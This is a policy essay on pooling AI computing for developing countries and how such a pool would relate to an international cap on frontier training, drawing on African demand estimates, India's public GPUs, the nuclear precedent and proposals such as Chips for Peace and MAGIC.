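The UN Secretary-General's report to the General Assembly, *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (2025), set out ways to pay for AI capacity in developing countries. It took account of a UN advisory body's recommendation for a global AI fund. These were options for governments to consider in July 2025, and all relied on voluntary contributions.

The report warns that countries without deliberate support may end up only consuming AI designed elsewhere or supplying resources for it. This resembles the argument that a pool would prolong dependence, and an underfunded pool could well do so. Voluntary funding would suit training courses and trial grants better than a facility whose chips need regular replacement.

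The UN's other new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first session in July 2026. States can speak there, but Magliveras points out that it cannot produce binding rules. A vote in a pool would cover fewer issues but could have more effect.

### How much computing do African countries want?

In October 2026, Nigeria proposed that African countries pool their computing so that researchers could do large-scale AI work no single country could manage (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). The suggested partners are Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya, and the reasons are high costs and limited infrastructure (Camara, *Le Nigéria propose de mutualiser la puissance de calcul*). This is the closest any of these initiatives comes to a pooled facility, but it is only a proposal.

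The Abuja conference that month was about the same idea. Nigeria's communications ministry led it, with partners that included the Ford and MacArthur foundations (Build Conference, *Building Africa's Shared Compute and AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Outside donors are therefore involved even in planning for local ownership.

The best published estimate of demand is from the technology entrepreneur Shikoh Gitau, who told the India summit that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. The need would grow to 7.5 million hours over three years, though it is unclear whether this is a new yearly rate or the three-year total at the current rate.

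The need is small. About 285 chips running all year would provide 2.5 million hours, and renting that time at October's H100 price would cost under $7 million. The 20,000-chip pool in the earlier example could meet the whole need with 1.4% of its capacity. The 1.5 million hours that Italy's Cineca and its partners announced for African innovators in February would cover 60% of one year's need.

Gitau's estimate probably counts projects that could start fairly soon, and it almost certainly excludes everyday use by the public. 100 million daily users would need 7,000 chips on average, on the assumptions used earlier to size the pool. People also don't ask for machines they have never had a chance to use. Her figure is a reasonable guide to what researchers could use in the first year or two, but a poor basis for deciding what a permanent guarantee should include.

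Nigeria alone wants to attract $750 million in private money for data centres and cloud services within 24 months, according to *Nigeria Targets $750m in Cloud and AI Infrastructure Investment Within 24 Months* (Whitehead, 2026). At Colossus's cost per chip, that would buy nearly 23,000 H100s if all of it went on chips, about 80 times as many as the whole continent needs by Gitau's estimate. Investors would be counting on commercial customers, many of them perhaps abroad.

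Small and uneven demand is a good argument for pooling. If 285 chips were divided equally among Africa's 54 countries, each country would get about five, too few to train a useful language model from scratch. Used together, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three months.

*UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the UN Development Programme and the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, have also made better access to computing a priority of a new African partnership. Phone companies could help deliver AI services to people who have no computer, but making access a priority is a much weaker commitment than promising a number of computing hours.

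### India's public chips and the Maitri platform

India has taken a national route. Its AI mission provides for more than 38,000 GPUs as public infrastructure, and officials compare them to water and electricity. If they ran all year, they would supply about 130 times the GPU-hours that Gitau estimates for Africa, which has a similar population.

Even this is modest for a country of India's size, at about 26 chips per million people, compared with 42 in the earlier example of a pool that served 500 million. The Indian chips are mainly useful for researchers, start-ups and public projects, and could not support heavy daily use by the whole population.

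Garg's working group also proposed Maitri ("friendship" in Hindi), a platform through which countries could share computing, data and models. Maitri would be voluntary and non-binding, and each country could adopt the parts it wanted. That would make it easy to join, but no country could use it to demand chips from India.

Shaun Seow, who runs the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, doubted at the summit that distant countries could easily share machines. He cited delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds between places such as India and Indonesia. Such delays would matter for a robot or a live translation service, but a researcher in Jakarta running a week-long training job in Mumbai would not notice them, and someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would barely notice. His more serious objection is that many countries require certain data to stay within their borders, so a pool would need local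 sites or legal exceptions for health and tax records.

Seow suggested combining demand to get better prices from cloud companies. A group of states could do this immediately, without building anything, and find out how much computing time their researchers actually used before paying for a pool.

### What holds countries back?

Developing countries with cheap electricity rarely attract data centres, which suggests that a lack of chips is not their only problem. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, Lokshin (2026) uses a trade model of 85 countries to examine why cheap electricity rarely attracts data centres to these countries.

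Lokshin starts with the cost of producing an hour of computing from electricity, hardware and buildings. Hardware accounts for about 90% of it and costs roughly the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Lokshin then adds two drawbacks of selling abroad: network delay makes the service less valuable with distance, and buyers who distrust the producing country's government or laws treat its service as more expensive than its price.

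These extra costs can easily outweigh cheap power. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity, enough for around 3,300 H100s. Malaysia, India and Brazil receive the most investment among developing economies despite only average costs. When Lokshin adds distrust by buyers in rich countries to the model, poorer producers lose nearly all their potential exports.

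Borrowing costs matter too. If a local operator pays ten percentage points more for financing than a large company from a rich country, each GPU hour costs about $0.29 more. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. For a pool with 20,000 chips, the higher financing cost would add about $51 million a year.

Lokshin concludes that the main constraint is institutional credibility, meaning enforceable rules on data, stable regulation, reliable power contracts, access to finance and political alignment with buyers. This is convincing for countries that want to export computing, but it applies less directly to a pool. A Zambian university with free chip time would not look for the most trusted supplier, and members would not need foreign customers. Distrust is also hard to measure, so the model's estimate of its effect is less reliable than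 the hardware costs.

The model still suggests that rich members could help poor ones a great deal just by guaranteeing the pool's loans. It also suggests that choosing a site mainly for its cheap electricity would be a mistake, because the savings would be small compared with the cost of a host that lenders did not trust.

Other evidence points to shortages that chips cannot fix:

- **Electricity and networks.** The Abuja organisers cited shortages of power, connectivity, bandwidth and skilled workers. Nigeria ranks highest in Gitau's index of demand for computing because it has many internet users and strong online commerce, but poor power supply and weak institutions make it less ready for investment.
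- **Data and suitable models.** Martin Tisné, France's envoy for public-interest AI, warned at the India summit about "white elephant" data centres that stand idle because a country lacks local data, appropriate models or people to use them.
- **Adoption.** Even a generous supply of AI would miss the many people who are still offline.

Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, asked whether developing countries should put computing before basic needs such as electricity. A pool would ease this conflict if its machines were in another country, because the 30 megawatts needed for 20,000 H100s would come from that country's grid. Money spent on computing might still be better spent on basic needs at home.

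This evidence suggests that a pool should begin with engineers, data and trial projects, and expand as members use more. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, recommended something similar in Shanghai. He prioritised talent, projects with quick results, and a shared record of what Global South countries had learned from building data centres, to help others make better decisions about budgets and suppliers.

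### The case for shared access

Supporters of a pool can argue that people learn to build AI by building it. Courses can explain how to train a language model, but engineers also need to see runs fail, find the cause and try again. Five chips per country would give them little chance to practice this on large runs, while a pool could lend several hundred chips to one team for a week and then to the next.

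Shared access would also protect poor countries from some expensive mistakes. A government that built its own data centre too early might have to pay for idle chips until they became obsolete. In a pool, other members could use its spare computing time, and the government would learn what it needed before buying anything. The pool's record of prices, failures and running costs would be useful even to members that later built their own data centres.

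Poor states could also gain bargaining power. Besides buying time or models jointly, they could vote together for work that companies neglect.

For many of these states, the realistic alternative is dependence on a company or a single foreign government. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI technology, but she considers the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to create technology organisations. Many countries cannot afford the best American models and are wary of institutions whose rules others wrote. A pool they partly owned would address both concerns better than a gift from China or the United States.

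### The case that a pool would prolong dependence

Critics could reply that renting a machine remotely teaches people much less than running one. Running one means choosing the chips, connecting them, repairing the network and deciding which jobs go first. If the site is in Finland or Virginia, mostly local engineers will learn these skills. African users will get better at using the service, but the pool will still need the same foreign experts ten years later.

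Free access could also harm local suppliers. Nigeria hopes private investors will pay for new data centres, but those investors need customers. If universities and ministries can use the pool without paying, a Nigerian cloud company may lose clients that would have helped it grow. Food aid can damage local farming in the same way when local farmers have crops to sell.

Technical habits would strengthen the dependence. Engineers write software for particular chips and tools, and moving it to others can take months. A ministry that built its services around one supplier's system would find switching expensive, even if the pool placed no legal restrictions on leaving. SESEC similarly asks whether WAICO's open membership will bring real diversity or lead members to adopt Chinese standards.

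The leaders might also keep control of the agenda. Rich members have more researchers to write proposals, more lawyers to draft rules and more staff to attend every meeting. Even with equal votes, poor members could spend most of their time responding to others' plans.

A stock cap would make the risk of prolonged dependence more serious, because a country with a small quota might never be allowed to build enough compute of its own to stop relying on the pool. This objection is much stronger if quotas are fixed at today's shares than if a country's quota can grow as it gains engineers and users.

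Both cases are plausible, and the design of the pool would largely decide between them. Several measures would make dependence less likely:

- **A site in a developing region.** If the pool had four sites, members could put one in Africa, provided lenders and users trusted the host. Local engineers should hold senior posts there from the start.
- **Exchanges of staff.** Engineers from poor members could work at the pool for two years and then receive a grant to set up a team at home. Without the grant, many would probably take jobs abroad.
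- **Vouchers for local computing.** Members could spend part of their allocation with approved companies at home, so that the pool did not take all of those companies' public customers.
- **Portable software.** The pool could require publicly funded projects to work on at least two types of chip.

Each measure costs money. A regional site may need expensive backup power, and supporting two types of chip takes extra engineers. A pool run only to maximize computing per dollar would adopt none of these measures, and critics would then have a good case against it.

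### How could members tell the difference?

Total use would be a misleading measure, because it would rise in either case. Suppose Zambia used 90% of its allocation after five years. The figure would be the same whether Zambian teams had designed the projects or a foreign contractor had done all the work. More specific signs would separate the two:

| What to measure | Sign of growing capacity | Sign of dependence |
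|---|---|---|
| Who designs and runs projects | Local teams lead a rising share | Foreign partners use most of the hours |
| Who runs the machines | Engineers from poor members hold more senior posts | They attend courses but seldom get jobs |
| Who wins time in open competition | First-time users later win without reserved places | The same few universities keep winning |
| Computing at home | Local capacity grows alongside the pool | Local companies lose customers and close |
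| Ability to leave | A public service can move to other machines within weeks | It works only on the pool's system |
| Who sets the agenda | Poor members' proposals regularly pass | They vote almost entirely on other states' plans |

Members would have to record their starting position before the pool opened. Otherwise, evaluators could credit the pool with engineers who were already working and data centres that investors had already planned. Comparing early members with similar countries that joined two or three years later would give better evidence of the pool's effect than a before-and-after comparison, though better-prepared countries will probably join first, which would bias the results.

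Four years, about one generation of chips, seems a fair time for a first review. Some results would take longer to appear, since a student who started university when the pool opened might only just have graduated by then. Under a stock cap, reviewers would also need to check how much of its quota a country had used, because a country with a full quota could not add capacity however skilled its engineers had become.

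A member's ability to leave the pool is the easiest to test directly. Once a year, each member could move one important service, such as a tax helpline, to machines outside the pool for a day. If the service failed, the pool would have to pay engineers from that country to fix it.

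## Would a pool strengthen or weaken limits on frontier training?

A state that joined a pool under a cap would accept a limit on its own AI development and let inspectors check that it complied, in return for an assured share of computing or models. This could bring more states under the cap and keep them there, but it could also give some of them the chips, skills or votes to undo the cap.

### The nuclear precedent

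The usual model for this trade is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge.

Members have only partly kept that promise, and the treaty never stated how much anyone had to supply. The IAEA helps poorer countries use radiation to treat cancer and control insect pests, but much of this work depends on voluntary contributions. South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station. Suppliers are only partly to blame, because reactors cost billions of dollars and need a strong electricity grid.

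India's case damaged trust more. In 1974, it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then tightened their rules for everyone. India had never joined the treaty, yet in 2008 the same exporters exempted it from some of those rules. States that had given up nuclear weapons to get nuclear technology saw India get much of the same access without giving them up. A compute pool would invite the same resentment if states outside the cap could buy its services on equal terms.

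The promise not to build weapons has held up better. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and only North Korea among them joined the treaty and then left. But many members also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, so it is hard to tell how much the offer of technology contributed.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. A training cap that applied equally to the United States and China would be fairer. National quotas based on present compute holdings would be much closer to the treaty's arrangement.

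### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapts this bargain to AI. The name refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on nuclear technology. Member states would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes.
- Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
- They would stop outsiders from undermining the agreement, for example by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing.

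Benefit-sharing would compensate states for accepting the other two commitments. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to models, help in adapting them, dedicated inference capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these states to lead in deciding what would make the offer attractive. He concedes that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes fell short, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

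Chips for Peace proposes regulating models with dangerous capabilities and leaving most other development alone, with no cap on compute. Members would give up more under a cap, so they could reasonably demand more in return.

The offer comes with a threat to expel states that break the rules. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, by O'Keefe's account, and could cut those states off. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This advantage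 would shrink if China built an independent chip industry.

O'Keefe warns that a state could take the shared chips and models and then abandon the agreement. A pool addresses this problem fairly well, because a state that receives 1,000 chips at home can keep them when it leaves, whereas its share of a pool stays in the pool's data centre. A departing state would still keep its trained engineers and any models it had downloaded.

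Losing pool time would be a weak penalty on its own. At October's prices, renting 1,000 chips for a year costs about $24 million. A company that wanted to build a billion-dollar data centre out of inspectors' reach could easily offer a government more than that. The pool would therefore need to be backed by export controls, at least until a cap made computing much more valuable.

### Which limit should apply to the pool?

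The pool's effect on frontier training would depend heavily on what the pool itself could train.

| Design | What members would get | Advantage for the cap | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same cap as everyone else | Chip time, and models up to the cap | No exceptions to argue about | Members may press for a higher cap |
| Sole permission to exceed the cap | Research results and use of approved models | Advanced work happens in one known place | Whoever controls the pool controls the most advanced AI |
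| Only safety research and existing models | Inference and safety findings | A large training run would be an obvious breach | Members may see the pool as second-rate and build elsewhere |

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the best-known plan for an exclusive developer. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would ban larger training runs everywhere else and require cloud companies to enforce the ban. They would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to non-member states.

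MAGIC would first experiment with models at about the level of GPT-4, which according to Belfield took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so it would start at about 20 times the limit for everyone else. Its researchers would try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific, such as medical discoveries, which the consortium could share with every member at little extra cost.

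The consortium would be open to all states, but few of their scientists would work there. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that inclusion conflicts with security and suggest broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the research. Staff would work in isolated groups under strict secrecy agreements. An optional "compute bank" with remote access, which the proposal mentions only in a footnote, is the closest it comes to offering a pool to a researcher in Lusaka.

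The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to any of it. The companies with the most advanced models would have to stop their largest projects, and the United States would have to give up control of a technology in which it leads.

Exclusive permission would not necessarily slow AI down either. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, as Forethought describes it, would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, to put the project clearly ahead of its rivals. He accepts that AGI would arrive sooner, because he thinks a project with a secure lead could afford to pause at dangerous moments. The risk is that the project's leaders would not pause once they were ahead.

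Restricting the pool to safety research also carries some risk. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that safety researchers might find ways to get the same abilities from smaller models. Applying those methods to the largest models could make them much more powerful. The pool would therefore have to review safety findings before releasing them, even to its own members.

If a pool is meant to guarantee access, holding it to the same cap as everyone else is probably the best choice. Members could train their own models, and inspectors could apply one rule at every site. Giving the pool sole permission to exceed the cap makes sense only if training above the cap has actually stopped elsewhere, and a pool open to most of the world would be a poor place to keep the most dangerous models.

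### How a pool could help

A pool would give inspectors fewer places to visit. Suppose 30 states each wanted 600 chips. If each built at home, inspectors would need access to 30 sites in 30 countries, with different laws and record-keeping standards. The same 18,000 chips could fit in a pool with four sites, which would keep one set of records.

A pool of 20,000 chips would hold only about 0.1% of the world's present capacity. Most of the inspectors' work would still be in the United States and China, and they would still have to search for hidden data centres everywhere. The pool would mainly save them from watching dozens of small national projects.

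States would also have less reason to build in secret. A health ministry that could get computing lawfully would gain little from hiding a cluster, and a government caught with one could no longer claim that it had no alternative. This argument is much weaker for governments that want AI for weapons, which might be the most worrying ones, because the pool would refuse such work.

The pool's largest benefit may be wider support for the cap. Many governments would see a cap designed only by the leading powers as a way to protect those powers' lead. If 100 states relied on the pool, a leading power that broke the cap would also be damaging an institution they valued. Those states might then be more willing to impose sanctions, but only if the pool had already given them something useful.

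### How it could do harm

A host government could seize the machines. At 40% of theoretical speed, 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the low cap in MIRI's draft, in about five months. If the chips were split equally among four countries, a host that seized one site would need about 19 months for the same run. Other members would notice within hours and would have time to respond with shutdown keys, sanctions or stronger measures.

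It also matters which country hosts the pool. Those 20,000 chips are less than 0.2% of what the United States already has, so seizing them would hardly help it break a cap. But they could make a large difference to a state with almost no chips, if it also had the engineers to use them.

Seizure would be far more serious at an exclusive developer, because the host could take models that nobody else was allowed to build. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. MacAskill would put half of the project's data centres in the United States, but he would encrypt the models and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock a model. Encryption protects a stored model better than one in use, because chips have to decrypt the parameters to run the model.

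A pool would also train more people in frontier methods, and some of them might later work on a secret national project. MAGIC would ban its scientists from similar work after they leave, but a pool meant to send engineers home to start their own teams could hardly do the same.

The best reply to the concern that a pool would spread training expertise is that engineers can't train a large model without chips, and that a pool under a low cap would teach them few of the frontier companies' secrets. This reply gets weaker as algorithms improve and smaller clusters become more useful. The pool could limit the risk by restricting work on more efficient training while still widely teaching members to run, adapt and test models.

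A pool that tried to reach the frontier before a cap existed would join the race. Companies and governments might speed up to stay ahead of it, and it would buy chips in a market already short of them. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that includes MAGIC, relies on a global compute cap to keep the consortium out of such a race. This works only if the cap covers every serious rival. A project led by democracies might well exclude China, which Forethought lists as a possible cause of racing or conflict. A pool that ran existing models and adapted them for local use would put much less pressure on the leaders.

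Members might also use their votes to raise the limit. A higher cap would make the expensive facility they had paid for and its engineers more valuable, and the engineers would want to train larger models. Members would have little influence over the limit under MIRI's draft, which has a two-country council, but they could form a large bloc under a treaty that gave every party a say.

The pool's members would also have a reason to defend the cap. Without it, the leading companies would pull further ahead, and the pool's machines would soon be small by comparison. Which interest was stronger would depend on how much better a slightly larger model was.

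One precaution is to keep the body that sets the cap separate from the one that runs the pool. Belfield proposes a single international agency that would both promote access to AI and monitor compliance, much as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. But agencies that promote a technology tend to inspect it leniently. The United States abolished its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A separate cap authority could still get technical advice from the pool, as long as the pool's managers had no vote.

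### Is a "CERN for AI" a distraction?

Some AI safety campaigners think governments should work on a treaty instead of a shared laboratory. The treaty would set "red lines", meaning bans on specified dangerous capabilities or uses, and an inspection body modelled on the IAEA would follow.

They argue that the politically realistic version of a CERN for AI is a new laboratory that would try to catch up with the leading companies, but would probably stay behind them and do little for safety. A version that combined a pause with a merger of the companies' projects would help a great deal, but the companies are very unlikely to accept it.

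The argument assumes that catastrophe could be only a few years away, so governments should do the most urgent thing first. It also assumes that safety suffers mainly from a lack of political will and enforcement, which more research would not fix.

If the first premise is right, it is a strong reason to oppose any pool that would take years to build. A pool that started with rented chips would be less vulnerable to this objection, but diplomats would still have to negotiate its rules at the same time as the red lines.

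Enforcement depends partly on research, because inspectors need reliable ways to tell what a data centre is computing and whether a model has exceeded a limit, and many of these methods are unfinished. A shared facility could test them on real workloads. Access could also create some of the political will that the campaigners find missing, since it gives states without chips a reason to sign. The campaigners' criticism applies much better to a European laboratory competing with American companies than to a pool offered in exchange for accepting limits.

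Others see the institutions as complementary. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a grant for Belfield's work on two "reinforcing" bodies, one to monitor computing and the other to combine frontier training in a joint project.

Inspection also has limits. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) urges governments to consider the weaknesses of the nuclear model before copying it. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage argues from the Iranian crisis that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. An agency can report where the large data centres are, but governments still have to decide what to do about a violation, and they may choose force. Brundage has separately outlined a “CERN for AI”, in which countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project.

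### What Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also supports the idea of a shared laboratory. Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed him at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, when he was the company's chief executive. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) summarises the conversation. Chang asked whether he would support a pause in building larger models if every other company agreed to one.

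Hassabis replied, "I think so," according to the passage reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He said he had always hoped researchers would collaborate as AGI came close, perhaps in an international equivalent of CERN, with the best minds taking the "final steps in a very rigorous scientific way" and philosophers, economists and social scientists helping. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

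The journalist Robert Wright commented that this was easy to say because nobody expected all the other companies to agree. The criticism is fair, though Hassabis named the same obstacle himself. His remarks support joint work under a general halt, which resembles MAGIC. They offer much less support for a laboratory that joins the race, and he did not mention guaranteed computing for states without chips.

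By July, Hassabis's emphasis had changed. His essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body led by the United States and funded mostly by industry. Companies would at first voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become a condition of selling in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis hoped this would lead to international standards and access to AI's benefits for everyone, but the essay does not mention a CERN. In August, Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reported that he was moving away from the daily running of Google DeepMind and pressing for independent oversight.

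This sequence, with standards first and wider cooperation later, is close to what the critics of a CERN for AI recommend. It also leaves access until last, when the leading country would have the least need to offer it.

### Before the cap, with it, or after it?

Nuclear institutions mostly came before the rules, although nuclear history is sometimes cited as an example of the opposite order. Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology in 1953, Canada agreed to supply India's reactor in 1956, the IAEA began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. Early access built up expertise and an inspection service that the treaty could later use, but it also gave India material for a bomb.

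A pool built before a cap would let states test the voting, screening and accounting while the stakes were lower. But members would receive computing without accepting any limit, and they might resist one later. The founding agreement could reduce this problem by binding the pool to any future cap and withholding, say, half of each member's computing time until that member signed the cap. Such a pool should avoid frontier training, because no halt on that training would yet be in place to protect it from a race.

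**A pool created with the cap** fits the bargain best, since each side could make its promise depend on the other's. The difficulty is that states would accept inspections immediately but might wait two or three years for a data centre to be built. Renting 20,000 H100s in the meantime would cost about $480 million a year at October's price, if that many were available. The leading powers could avoid a shortage by lending chips they already have.

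If the pool were left until after the cap was in place, poor states would have to rely on a promise. They would already have given up their main source of leverage, and the leading powers would have less reason to pay for the pool. If the cap also limited chip production or had divided the whole stock of chips into national quotas, someone would have to give up capacity to the pool. A low training cap might help a little by freeing chips that companies had used for large runs, but the companies would probably want them for inference.

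States could protect themselves by making their limits under the treaty depend on a deadline for supplying computing. For example, a member's limits might lapse if it had received no computing within a year. But then construction or shipping delays could start to undo the cap, so the treaty should require the leading powers to supply the missing computing time from their own data centres before any limits lapse.
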